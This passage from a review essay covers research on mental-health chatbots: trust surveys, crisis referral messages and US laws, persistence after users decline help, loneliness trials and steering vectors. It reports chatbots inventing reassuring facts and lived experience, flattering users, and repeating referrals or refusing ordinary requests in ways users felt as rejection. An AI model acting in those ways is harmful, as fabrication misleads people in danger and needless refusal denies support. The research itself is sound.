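| Privacy | 0.486 | 0.138 | 0.235 |
| Personalisation | 0.261 | 0.312 | 0.239 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.153 | 0.263 | 0.178 |
| Bias | −0.111 | −0.297 | −0.180 |

The numbers are in SDs. If two users differ by 1 SD in how personalised they find the chatbot but give it the same scores for privacy, humanlikeness and bias, the model predicts a difference of 0.261 SD in trust. For privacy the figure is almost twice as large. Personalisation catches up in the last column because it has the strongest link to perceived benefits. Trust has a link of 0.348 to use and perceived benefits one of 0.476, so for personalisation the combined figure is:

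(0.261 × 0.348) + (0.312 × 0.476) = 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24

Usefulness therefore accounts for more than half of the connection between personalisation and use. People may go back to a chatbot that tailors its answers mainly because they find those answers useful.

"Humanlikeness" combines questions about empathy with questions about seeming human, because people who scored a chatbot highly on one tended to do so on the other. The model therefore can't separate understanding from warmth, although Cao's participants did when they had time to explain themselves. The figure for privacy may be too high, because answers about privacy and trust were related almost too closely to treat the two as distinct by the usual limit, and the survey may partly have measured one attitude twice.

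The link between personalisation and trust also varied by region. It was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and not significant in the UK and US. Yet Cao's participants all lived in the US and most of Volpato's in the UK, and they praised chatbots for this kind of attention to their situation. These findings are compatible because someone who praises tailored replies in an interview isn't comparing them with privacy, whereas the model estimates the link between personalisation and trust after controlling for privacy and the other perceptions.

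The survey is a weak test of whether vague replies destroy trust. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so trust may have made the chatbot seem more personal, rather than personalisation building trust. They also asked about chatbots in general, not particular replies. The analysis covers only people who had used AI for support, some of whom presumably stayed because their chatbot answered well enough. The results suggest that personalisation is one of several influences on trust, and probably not the largest.

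### Personal detail that earns too much trust

A specific reply shows that the chatbot registered the message, but not that its advice is right. One of Volpato's participants, Owen, had cut off contact with an abusive relative and feared that the relative would come looking. The chatbot answered that it had "seen many other people" in that situation and that their abusers had not found any of them. The reply addressed Owen's specific fear, but the chatbot had made it up, and someone who believed it might have stopped taking precautions.

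RecoveryTeller gained trust in a similar way. One participant told it that its advice felt more genuine because it "comes from your experience". Others did not believe that a chatbot had been ill but assumed that its developers had built it from the stories of people who had recovered. The model had made the stories up, because Choi and colleagues had no vetted collection to draw on. The advice may still have been sound, but these participants trusted it for a mistaken reason.

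A chatbot can also seem perceptive by saying things that are true of most people. In Cao's study, a chatbot named the reasons behind a participant's feelings. It may have understood him well, or it may have offered a common explanation in which he recognised himself, as readers do with horoscopes. He would feel understood either way, but he would have grounds to rely on its next piece of advice only if it had understood him well.

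Volpato and colleagues describe a version of this problem that develops more slowly. Chatbots in their transcripts copied users' slang and called them "mate" or "brother", and many participants had learned to adjust the replies to their taste. This makes a chatbot familiar, which can feel like trust even if the user has never weighed the risks of relying on it. Most participants said they judged the answers for themselves, but in the interviews 11 also described habitual use or growing closeness. One of them talked to the chatbot without much thought, as "an emotional dump".

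Feeling understood also affects what people reveal. Almost all of Cao's participants said they shared more with a chatbot when it seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data, but a chatbot's apparent empathy doesn't affect how long the company stores what users share or who can read it.

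## Users' accounts of scripted safety messages

When a user who has come to trust a chatbot tells it that they want to die, a previously warm chatbot may reply with a few stock sentences, saying that it is only an AI and giving the number of a crisis line. This reply would fit anyone, like a vague answer to an everyday problem, but here the company makes it generic on purpose. The company may be breaking the law if its chatbot doesn't send such a message.

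The change of tone can have two causes. Some companies run separate software that scans conversations for signs of danger and sends a prewritten message when it finds them. Developers also train LLMs themselves to recommend human help, in which case the wording varies but the advice is much the same.

### What the messages are for

Companies use scripted safety messages partly to limit harm, since nobody can fully predict what an LLM will write to a person in danger. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4o answered a thinly veiled suicidal message as an ordinary factual question. A prewritten message can't encourage self-harm or give out dangerous information, but it helps only if the software detects the danger.

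The messages are also meant to bring in a person, who can do things a chatbot can't, such as sitting with someone through the night. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce the immediate risk for callers. They also cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people.

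### What the law requires operators to say

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

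The same law requires two other standard messages. An operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them of this at least every three hours and suggest taking a break.

New York has a similar rule. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a service such as 988, the US crisis line. The law took effect in November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

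Neither state prescribes the wording of the referral or requires the chatbot to end the conversation. An operator could therefore comply by responding to what the user said and also giving the number. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) worry that such laws may still encourage standardised messages, because companies will choose what is easiest to defend legally. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, but not whether anyone used them.

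California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, which will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after what Senator Steve Padilla's office calls "coaching by ChatGPT". An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 1119*) did not change the wording of the existing duty to refer users to crisis services.

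### How users experience the switch

In early 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people from eight countries, aged 17 to 60, who had used LLM chatbots for their mental health (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024). They recruited participants through user forums, King's College London and LinkedIn, and did not pay them. Most participants used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, and most described chatbots as patient, kind and understanding.

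A majority also said that safety messages had disrupted this. Li, 18, described showing strong emotion and being rejected: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, told a chatbot that she had already called a local crisis line and that it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional, when she wanted "some acceptance and warm hug".

One participant, A.D., began to avoid anything that might get his messages flagged. This is a rare report of a user disclosing less after a poor reply. It is a problem for a safety measure because software can't detect a danger the user has learned not to mention. Parental alerts could have the same effect on teenagers, though nobody has yet been able to study this.

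Not every user described being referred elsewhere as rejection. AirGee, 44, said that Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist if things got too dark. But she already had a therapist, so Pi was referring her to someone she knew.

Siddals and colleagues report that being turned away by safety messages was the closest any participant came to describing harm. Their participants were mostly well educated, had milder conditions and had volunteered to talk about chatbots. The study could therefore easily have missed people whom chatbots had harmed in other ways.

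Ajmani and colleagues studied people in greater distress. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, recruited through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. Four had been actively suicidal at the time. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts: six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities.

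None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Referrals may still lead some users to call. The researchers do not report how many respondents received a referral. If all 53 did, the result would be compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 5%. If only 15 did, the rate could be as high as 18%. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, so they may have been unusually reluctant to call.

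Many did seek other kinds of help. After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. These figures are self-reported, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, so people with worse experiences are probably missing. Still, some people who won't call a stranger will apparently contact somebody they know.

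Tang and colleagues asked about all kinds of chatbot refusals, including refusals to write an angry letter. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used LLMs for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the US, and then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They recruited partly through mental health forums on Reddit. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

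Some users saw the chatbot differently after a refusal. One said he became angry and sad and "felt like I was losing a friend". Another mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what the company would do with the information he had shared.

Softer wording did not solve the problem for everyone. One woman preferred a blunt refusal because she could recognise it. When the chatbot mixed standard safety language into an otherwise friendly reply, she found it harder to tell what was happening and felt that the safety language "pollutes the voice" she relied on for support. She was also wary of the 988 crisis line because a call might bring the police to her door.

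The professionals generally favoured referral but recognised that it might feel like rejection. One said that a bare crisis number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". Another thought someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A third accepted that risk, reasoning that nobody can know how a person in crisis will interpret any other reply.

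Some users also changed their minds. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Survey participants likewise rated the long-term effects of refusals higher than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale). But they were mostly judging scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit, so they were mostly rating the effects they expected.

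### After the user declines

Anna's chatbot repeated its advice after she explained why it was no use to her. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how newer chatbots handle this. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, with no real users, on 17 chatbots from eight companies.

Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements written by clinicians. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five some intent to act. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user declined again each time the chatbot repeated the recommendation, up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history for ten more messages.

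The chatbots' first replies were nearly identical in substance. Every conversation included a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, and almost all named a specific service. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after users refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal (it continued through an average of 0.01), while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

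The severity of the user's statement made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed intent than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. However, the odds that they would raise the referral again after the change of subject were about ten times as high when the user expressed intent.

A chatbot that stops recommending a crisis line may still be monitoring the danger. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna also kept repeating the referral, and it asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject had changed.

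Chatbots that stopped trying to refer users to help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support (ρ = −0.80). After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Li might have welcomed that sentence, but it makes the kind of promise that Branch and Covaci object to. Gatekeeper training teaches ordinary people to respond to someone who is suicidal by connecting them with help, not by becoming their main support.

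When users declined outside help, chatbots rarely asked why. Of the 8,818 replies that urged such help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way of seeking it. This figure mostly reflects the most persistent chatbots, which produced most of the 8,818 replies. Asking might have revealed, as the interviews did, that Anna had already tried a crisis line and that the woman who was wary of 988 feared a visit from the police. With that information, a chatbot could have suggested a different service or helped them write to a friend.

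Newer chatbots persisted less than their predecessors in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues compared. The experiment could not measure what persistence achieves, so it does not show whether this change is for the worse. The researchers also used the models without the extra instructions and safety software that consumer apps may add, so their results describe how the LLMs write referrals and reveal little about prewritten messages that interrupt a conversation from outside the model.

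### Gentler wording and the case for referral

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt refusal is itself harmful. They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without a transition, which abandons the client and can cause distress and mistrust. Because people also confide in chatbots and come to feel safe with them, Ni and Yang suggest that a sudden cut-off may cause similar feelings and discourage users from seeking help elsewhere. Their evidence about chatbots is mainly a user's social media post and the interviews by Siddals and colleagues.

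They propose that a chatbot should explain its limits before any crisis. During one, it should acknowledge the user's feeling, say in plain language that a safety rule applies, and offer two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a planned call to a helpline. It should also make clear that the user didn't cause the interruption: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it should help the user plan the next step and check that the plan suits them.

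Much of this is sensible, including the question of what would make reaching out easier, which the tested chatbots failed to ask. Some of the sample wording is less convincing. One line proposes a step "within what's safe for both of us", although the chatbot is in no danger. Seitz found that people doubt a chatbot's authenticity when it claims to have feelings. Another line invites the user to come back and keep building on what is working, which could make the user more reliant on the chatbot. A person who is about to act may not read through several stages, so the crisis number should probably come early. Ni and Yang call the proposal a design hypothesis.

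Ajmani and colleagues similarly suggest a "bridge" conversation that prepares the user to contact a person. One of their experts would have the chatbot ask whether the user has somewhere to go or someone to see the next day. A professional in Tang's study would ask which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to try, so that the user makes a choice.

The argument for a standard referral depends on rare, grave cases, which interviews are worst at capturing. People who died cannot be interviewed, and someone who called a helpline and recovered may never volunteer for a study of chatbots. False alarms can also far outnumber correct flags. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, and that the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else (both error rates are invented). Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly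 seven in eight people who saw the message would not need it. Most complaints would come from these people, and their complaints could all be justified even if the message saved lives.

This argument holds only if the message helps the people who do need it. Li and Anna may have been among those people, and the message seems to have made things worse for them. The accounts are good evidence that a bare or repeated referral can feel like rejection. They are weak evidence that removing the referral would be safer, and no evidence that a warm reply without one would be enough.

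No trial appears to have compared a fixed crisis message with a tailored one for its effect on trust or help-seeking. Nepal and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the best way to continue after a refusal was still untested. A trial could give both groups the crisis number and vary only the surrounding words. If 2% of people contacted a service after the fixed message and 4% after the tailored one, a trial with about 1,140 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company sees that many such users in a day. A trial of that size could show whether more people reached help, but not whether more survived, because deaths are too rare.

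## Experiments lasting from one session to a week: short-term relief

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments with online participants in the US to test whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely, which users' accounts cannot show. People usually felt a little less lonely straight after a 15-minute chat, but this relief showed no sign of building up over a week.

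Julian De Freitas teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and Stefano Puntoni teaches marketing at the Wharton School. The other two authors, Zeliha and Ahmet Uğuralp, used to work in De Freitas's lab and co-founded Marsdata Academic in Ankara, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The authors declare no competing interests. The idea came from a case study of Replika, whose chief executive and investors said the app made users less lonely. But the researchers built their own chatbots for the experiments.

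### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023, the researchers recruited 601 online workers and assigned them to five groups for 15 minutes. One group chatted with "Jessie", a talkative GPT-3 chatbot, and a second chatted with Jessie but was told it was a person. The other three groups chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without any device. Before and after, participants rated how they felt at that moment from 0 to 100 on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale.

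| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | −0.25 |
| Chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 | −0.30 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | +0.15 |

The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by almost the same amount, but the groups were too small to show that they are equally effective. Based on the reported averages and test statistics, the true effect of the stranger could plausibly be anything from 6 points smaller than the chatbot's to 7 points larger. By the same calculation, the chatbot reduced loneliness by 3.7 points more than YouTube, give or take 4.7, so chance could explain the difference.

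The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, but the people who did nothing became lonelier, which widened the gap. Few people spend a lonely evening doing nothing, without even a phone, so this comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit.

The researchers also excluded about half of the people they had recruited, mostly because of a confusingly worded comprehension question. The results were still significant and in the same direction when the researchers included these people. The second row of the table is less reliable because it leaves out the 63% who did not believe Jessie was human. Those who did believe it may simply have had better conversations.

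The journal version, also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), tests whether the relief comes simply from saying what is on one's mind, as in journaling, or from distraction, as in watching YouTube. The chatbot reduced loneliness more than either activity, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas. The account does not give the size of the difference.

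### A companion against a task-only assistant

In May 2024, the researchers gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring version of Jessie. Another was a general assistant told to stay formal and offer no emotional responses. The third helped only with grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic, and declined everything else. After the chat, people also rated how heard they felt and how well the chatbot performed, such as whether it kept track of the conversation.

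| Chatbot | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 492 | 36.26 | 27.53 | 70.63 | 82.25 |
| General assistant | 441 | 35.80 | 33.70 | 24.85 | 68.92 |
| Limited chatbot | 448 | 36.58 | 37.09 | 11.51 | 51.17 |

Loneliness fell by 6.63 points (0.38 SD) more with the companion than with the assistant. This comparison is better evidence than the one with YouTube because the groups were much larger and everyone spent the time typing to the same underlying model.

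To find out whether feeling heard explained the difference, the researchers used a mediation analysis. It multiplies the companion's lead in feeling heard (45.78 points) by the extra relief that went with each point of feeling heard, among people who rated the chatbot's performance equally:

45.78 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

On this estimate, feeling heard accounts for most of the 6.63 points, and better performance adds about 1.2. Together they slightly exceed the total because the estimate for everything else is slightly negative. The working paper lists 2.7 for performance in this comparison and 1.2 in the comparison with the limited chatbot. These figures appear to be swapped, because the companion's lead in performance was more than twice as large over the limited chatbot.

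The analysis can't establish that feeling heard caused the relief, because the researchers randomized only which chatbot people used. Someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have rated Jessie more generously afterwards. One of the three questions about feeling heard, whether the chatbot "put itself in my shoes", is also closer to a measure of perceived empathy. The experiment is strong evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason.

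Asking about loneliness before the chat may reveal the study's purpose, so in another experiment 713 people rated their loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.62 after talking to the companion and 36.91 after talking to the limited chatbot, a difference of 0.40 SD. The relief therefore does not depend on asking about loneliness twice, though participants could still have guessed that a caring chatbot was supposed to help. In the 2023 experiment, people had expected to feel lonelier after talking to the chatbot than they did, so they were probably not just confirming their expectations.

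### A week of daily chats

In April 2024, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats with a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. A control group of 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. The researchers paid participants for each session, plus $15 for finishing the week, so people chatted on schedule, whether or not they felt lonely.

Loneliness fell from an average of 36.64 before a chat to 30.74 after it, a drop of 5.90 points or 0.20 SD. It dropped on all seven days, most on the first and by about the same amount on each of the other six. The larger drop on the first day is consistent with a novelty effect. A week is too short to rule one out, and in a later trial the gains in mood shrank over four weeks.

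More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group (23% against 14%), perhaps because the chats took much longer than the ratings. Including the dropouts made little difference to the results.

After a chat, people were about 5 points less lonely than the control group, although the difference was not significant on three of the seven days. This compares people who had just chatted with people who had not, so it cannot show whether the chatbot users were less lonely the next morning.

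Over the week, loneliness fell by 0.92 points a day in the chatbot group and by 1.42 points a day in the control group, which had no chatbot, so the chats did not produce a faster decline. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants in both groups may have found the daily questions caring and supportive. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says that the benefits do not accumulate across sessions and calls them "acute rather than durable relief".

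### Relief after a session and a lower baseline

Suppose Marta and Ines each talk to a chatbot every evening for a week, and each conversation lowers their loneliness scores by 10 points. Marta's score is back at 60 by the next evening, while Ines starts each evening 2 points lower than the evening before.

| | Day 1, before | Day 1, after | Day 7, before | Day 7, after | Average fall per chat | Change in starting level |
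|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Ines | 60 | 50 | 48 | 38 | 10 | −12 |

A study that reported only the average fall in loneliness per chat would give the same result for both women. But only Ines has become less lonely in general, because only her baseline, the level at which she starts each day, has fallen. The chatbot may not have caused all of that 12-point fall. If loneliness also fell by 9 points over the week among people who only answered the questions, the chats could account for about 3 points.

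How much Marta gains depends on how long the relief lasts, which De Freitas and colleagues did not measure. Suppose it fades steadily over four hours. She would then be 5 points less lonely, on average, for 4 of her 16 waking hours:

(5 × 4) / 16 = 1.25 points

A 10-point fall after a chat would lower her average loneliness for the day by little more than 1 point. That may still be worth 15 minutes, especially if the chat comes at the worst part of the evening. But "reduces loneliness" could describe either woman, and the week of daily chats provides no evidence that the chatbot's users changed in the way the table shows for Ines.

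Sasin also reports that lonelier people benefited more, but some of this pattern may be statistical. Someone who scores 80 for loneliness has more room to fall than someone who scores 15, and people who happen to score unusually high at first tend to score lower the next time, with or without a chatbot.

### A chatbot for reinterpreting stress

Cognitive reappraisal means coping with a stressful event by interpreting it differently, for example by treating a setback at work as a chance to learn. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a large US technology company try it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

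The chatbot asked 11 set questions conversationally. It asked what had happened, which part was most troubling, and what the person thought, felt and did as a result. Then it asked whether the event justified such strong feelings and whether it could be a challenge instead of a threat. The chatbot acknowledged each answer and asked for details, but it gave no advice and left people to reinterpret the event themselves. The conversation took 23 minutes on average.

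Participants' stress about the situation, rated on a single question from 1 to 5, fell from 3.38 to 3.09, a statistically significant drop of about 0.3 SD. The journal version, *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, gives the same figures. Participants also came to see stress as somewhat more useful, but their ratings of how demanding the situation was and how well they could cope did not change significantly.

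More than half of the participants rated their stress the same after the conversation as before it, which the average does not show. The statistical test ignores anyone who gave the same rating twice, and the reported results fit only if 43 of the 100 ratings changed. However, a five-point question can miss small changes in stress.

There was no control group, so the fall could have come from writing about the problem, taking a break from work or guessing what the researchers wanted. Software also detected less stress in people's messages towards the end of the conversation. But the early questions were about what was troubling them and the later ones were about opportunities, so people would probably have written more cheerfully by the end even if they felt no better.

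Participants disagreed about the chatbot's empathy. One wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another thought the chatbot was trying too hard. A third found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and a fourth said it still felt like the chatbot was trying to be understanding. The researchers had not asked about empathy, so it is unclear from these comments how many people held each view.

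Participants also disagreed about the set questions. Several found that their order helped them organise their thoughts, and one compared it to journaling with more structure. Others felt that the chatbot was following a script or asking for things they had already told it. One complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable, when the whole problem was that the other team was not.

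Bhattacharjee and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest, though two of the four work at Microsoft Research. They recruited participants through their affiliation with a technology company, and employees may be polite about a tool their colleagues are testing.

### Few controlled studies of stress

Few single-session studies of stress have a control group, and those from 2025 and 2026 make quite different comparisons. In one study, people recalled a frustrating experience with another person and spent 10 minutes telling Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, about it. In another session, they typed their thoughts into a Word document. Singapore Management University reports that venting to the chatbot reduced anger, fear and frustration more than journaling did, but perceived stress and sadness did not differ significantly.

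Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, told some of 279 participants that they were venting to an AI and others that they were venting to a person. An AI wrote all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Although the AI label lowers ratings of empathy, Hu's result suggests that it need not make a reply much less comforting. But everyone vented and received replies, so the experiment cannot show whether the replies helped more than venting without an answer or simply waiting.

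*Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of AI-generated stress activities with cognitive restructuring, an established exercise in which people question their negative thoughts. This is a more demanding test than a comparison with no activity, but it can show only which activity reduces stress more, not how much either helps compared with doing nothing. Because the two activities differ in several ways, the design also cannot identify which feature caused any difference in stress.

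### Whether one session can have a lasting effect

Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026), in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence in Positive and Existential Psychiatry*, describe a trial in which a single 30-minute session with a psychological first-aid chatbot reduced loneliness. They caution that many of the 24 trials they reviewed measured outcomes only at the end of treatment or soon after. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, conclude that evidence that companion chatbots produce a sustained reduction in loneliness is still emerging.

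*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) randomly assigned adults in the US and UK who had been through a breakup to either one chatbot session or questionnaires alone. The main outcome was distress about the breakup seven days later, when the pleasure of a friendly conversation should have worn off, and the trial found a sustained reduction. This chatbot tried to change what people believed about the breakup, and unlike company, a changed belief might well outlast the conversation.

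But the comparison group had no exercise to complete, so structured thinking about the breakup may have helped regardless of the chatbot. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison for relationship problems in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. They assigned 130 people to a session with the chatbot and 128 to a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. A trial that used such a writing task as the comparison and collected ratings a week later could show whether the conversation itself adds a lasting benefit.

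## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Trials lasting two to eight weeks measure people before their first conversation with a chatbot and again weeks later, so they can detect changes that last longer than an evening. In these trials, chatbots that offered only company had no clear lasting benefit, while two apps built around psychological exercises did better. But the trials gave their comparison groups very different things to do, which affects how effective a chatbot appears.

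### Daily company against other daily activities

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared a chatbot with a human partner. They recruited 296 students in their first term, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned the students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student, or write one sentence about their day. The students did this daily for two weeks and filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

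404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam. For a student who started at 40 on the 20-to-80 scale, these would be drops of 3.6 and 0.8 points. The one-sentence diary did as well as texting Sam.

Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively, validate feelings and be a supportive friend. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that the team had GPT rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and that Sam scored well above the human partners for empathy and engagement. GPT's ratings may be biased towards another LLM's style, but people usually rate chatbot replies higher too. Students also reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing their daily sentence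 in the diary, but Sam did no more to reduce their loneliness than the diary did.

De Freitas objects to the comparison because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and because it was unclear to him whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is fair. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) also reports that the pairs met in the laboratory, so each student was texting someone whose face they knew and whom they might see again on campus. An anonymous stranger might have helped less.

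The objection about memory looks weaker. Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave Sam a memory, so it could bring up something a student had mentioned days earlier, such as a barbecue. In a larger trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots a memory and found it made no difference to users' emotional or social health.

Human partners could also offer more than the text of their messages. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 37% of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the diary writers. Li's team suggests that a thoughtful message from a fellow student during exams shows that the sender values the friendship, which is Perry's argument about costly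 signals. Students also expressed less empathy to Sam than to a human partner, so Sam's users may have missed the chance to look after someone. The trial did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show which of them reduced loneliness.

Sam may also be a poor stand-in for commercial companions. Fisher notes that Sam's instructions described it as an AI friend and not a human peer, and told it not to press students to confide in it. Some commercial apps do more to encourage attachment.

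In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof that they had done their task, which they did on 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

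Replika's users reported a stronger wish for company on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions covered only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Using Replika may have encouraged people to seek out friends or reminded them of the company they lacked.

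Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships (ρ = 0.71 on the last day), but they did not score significantly higher on the social health scale. People can sincerely believe a chatbot has improved their social life even when their answers to a more detailed questionnaire show no sign of it.

### Setting the dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, asked whether it matters how much a chatbot behaves like a friend. They studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning models that show emotion, talk about themselves and signal interest in a bond with the user. They used a steering vector to control how strongly the model behaved this way.

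An LLM turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it produces the next piece of text. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one of the layers:

new list = old list + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the steering vector is added to the list. If the list had only two numbers, (2.0, 1.0), and the steering vector was (0.4, −0.2), the new list would be (2.4, 0.8) with λ = 1, (2.2, 0.9) with λ = 0.5, and (1.6, 1.2) with λ = −1. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and a reader could not pick out one that stands for warmth.

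To find the vector, the researchers collected thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a formal, impersonal one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the model more likely to write the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it made the impersonal one more likely. They left the model itself, Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged. In a preliminary study of 297 people, higher values of λ made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

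The researchers steered the model rather than writing "be friendly" in its instructions, because a participant might have undone a written instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated attempts, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

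The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as friendliness. The model scored 36.9% on sycophancy tests at λ = −1.5 and 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but its friendlier chatbots probably still flattered people more. Its results therefore reflect both friendliness and flattery, which may be realistic, since users of commercial chatbots complain about the same mixture.

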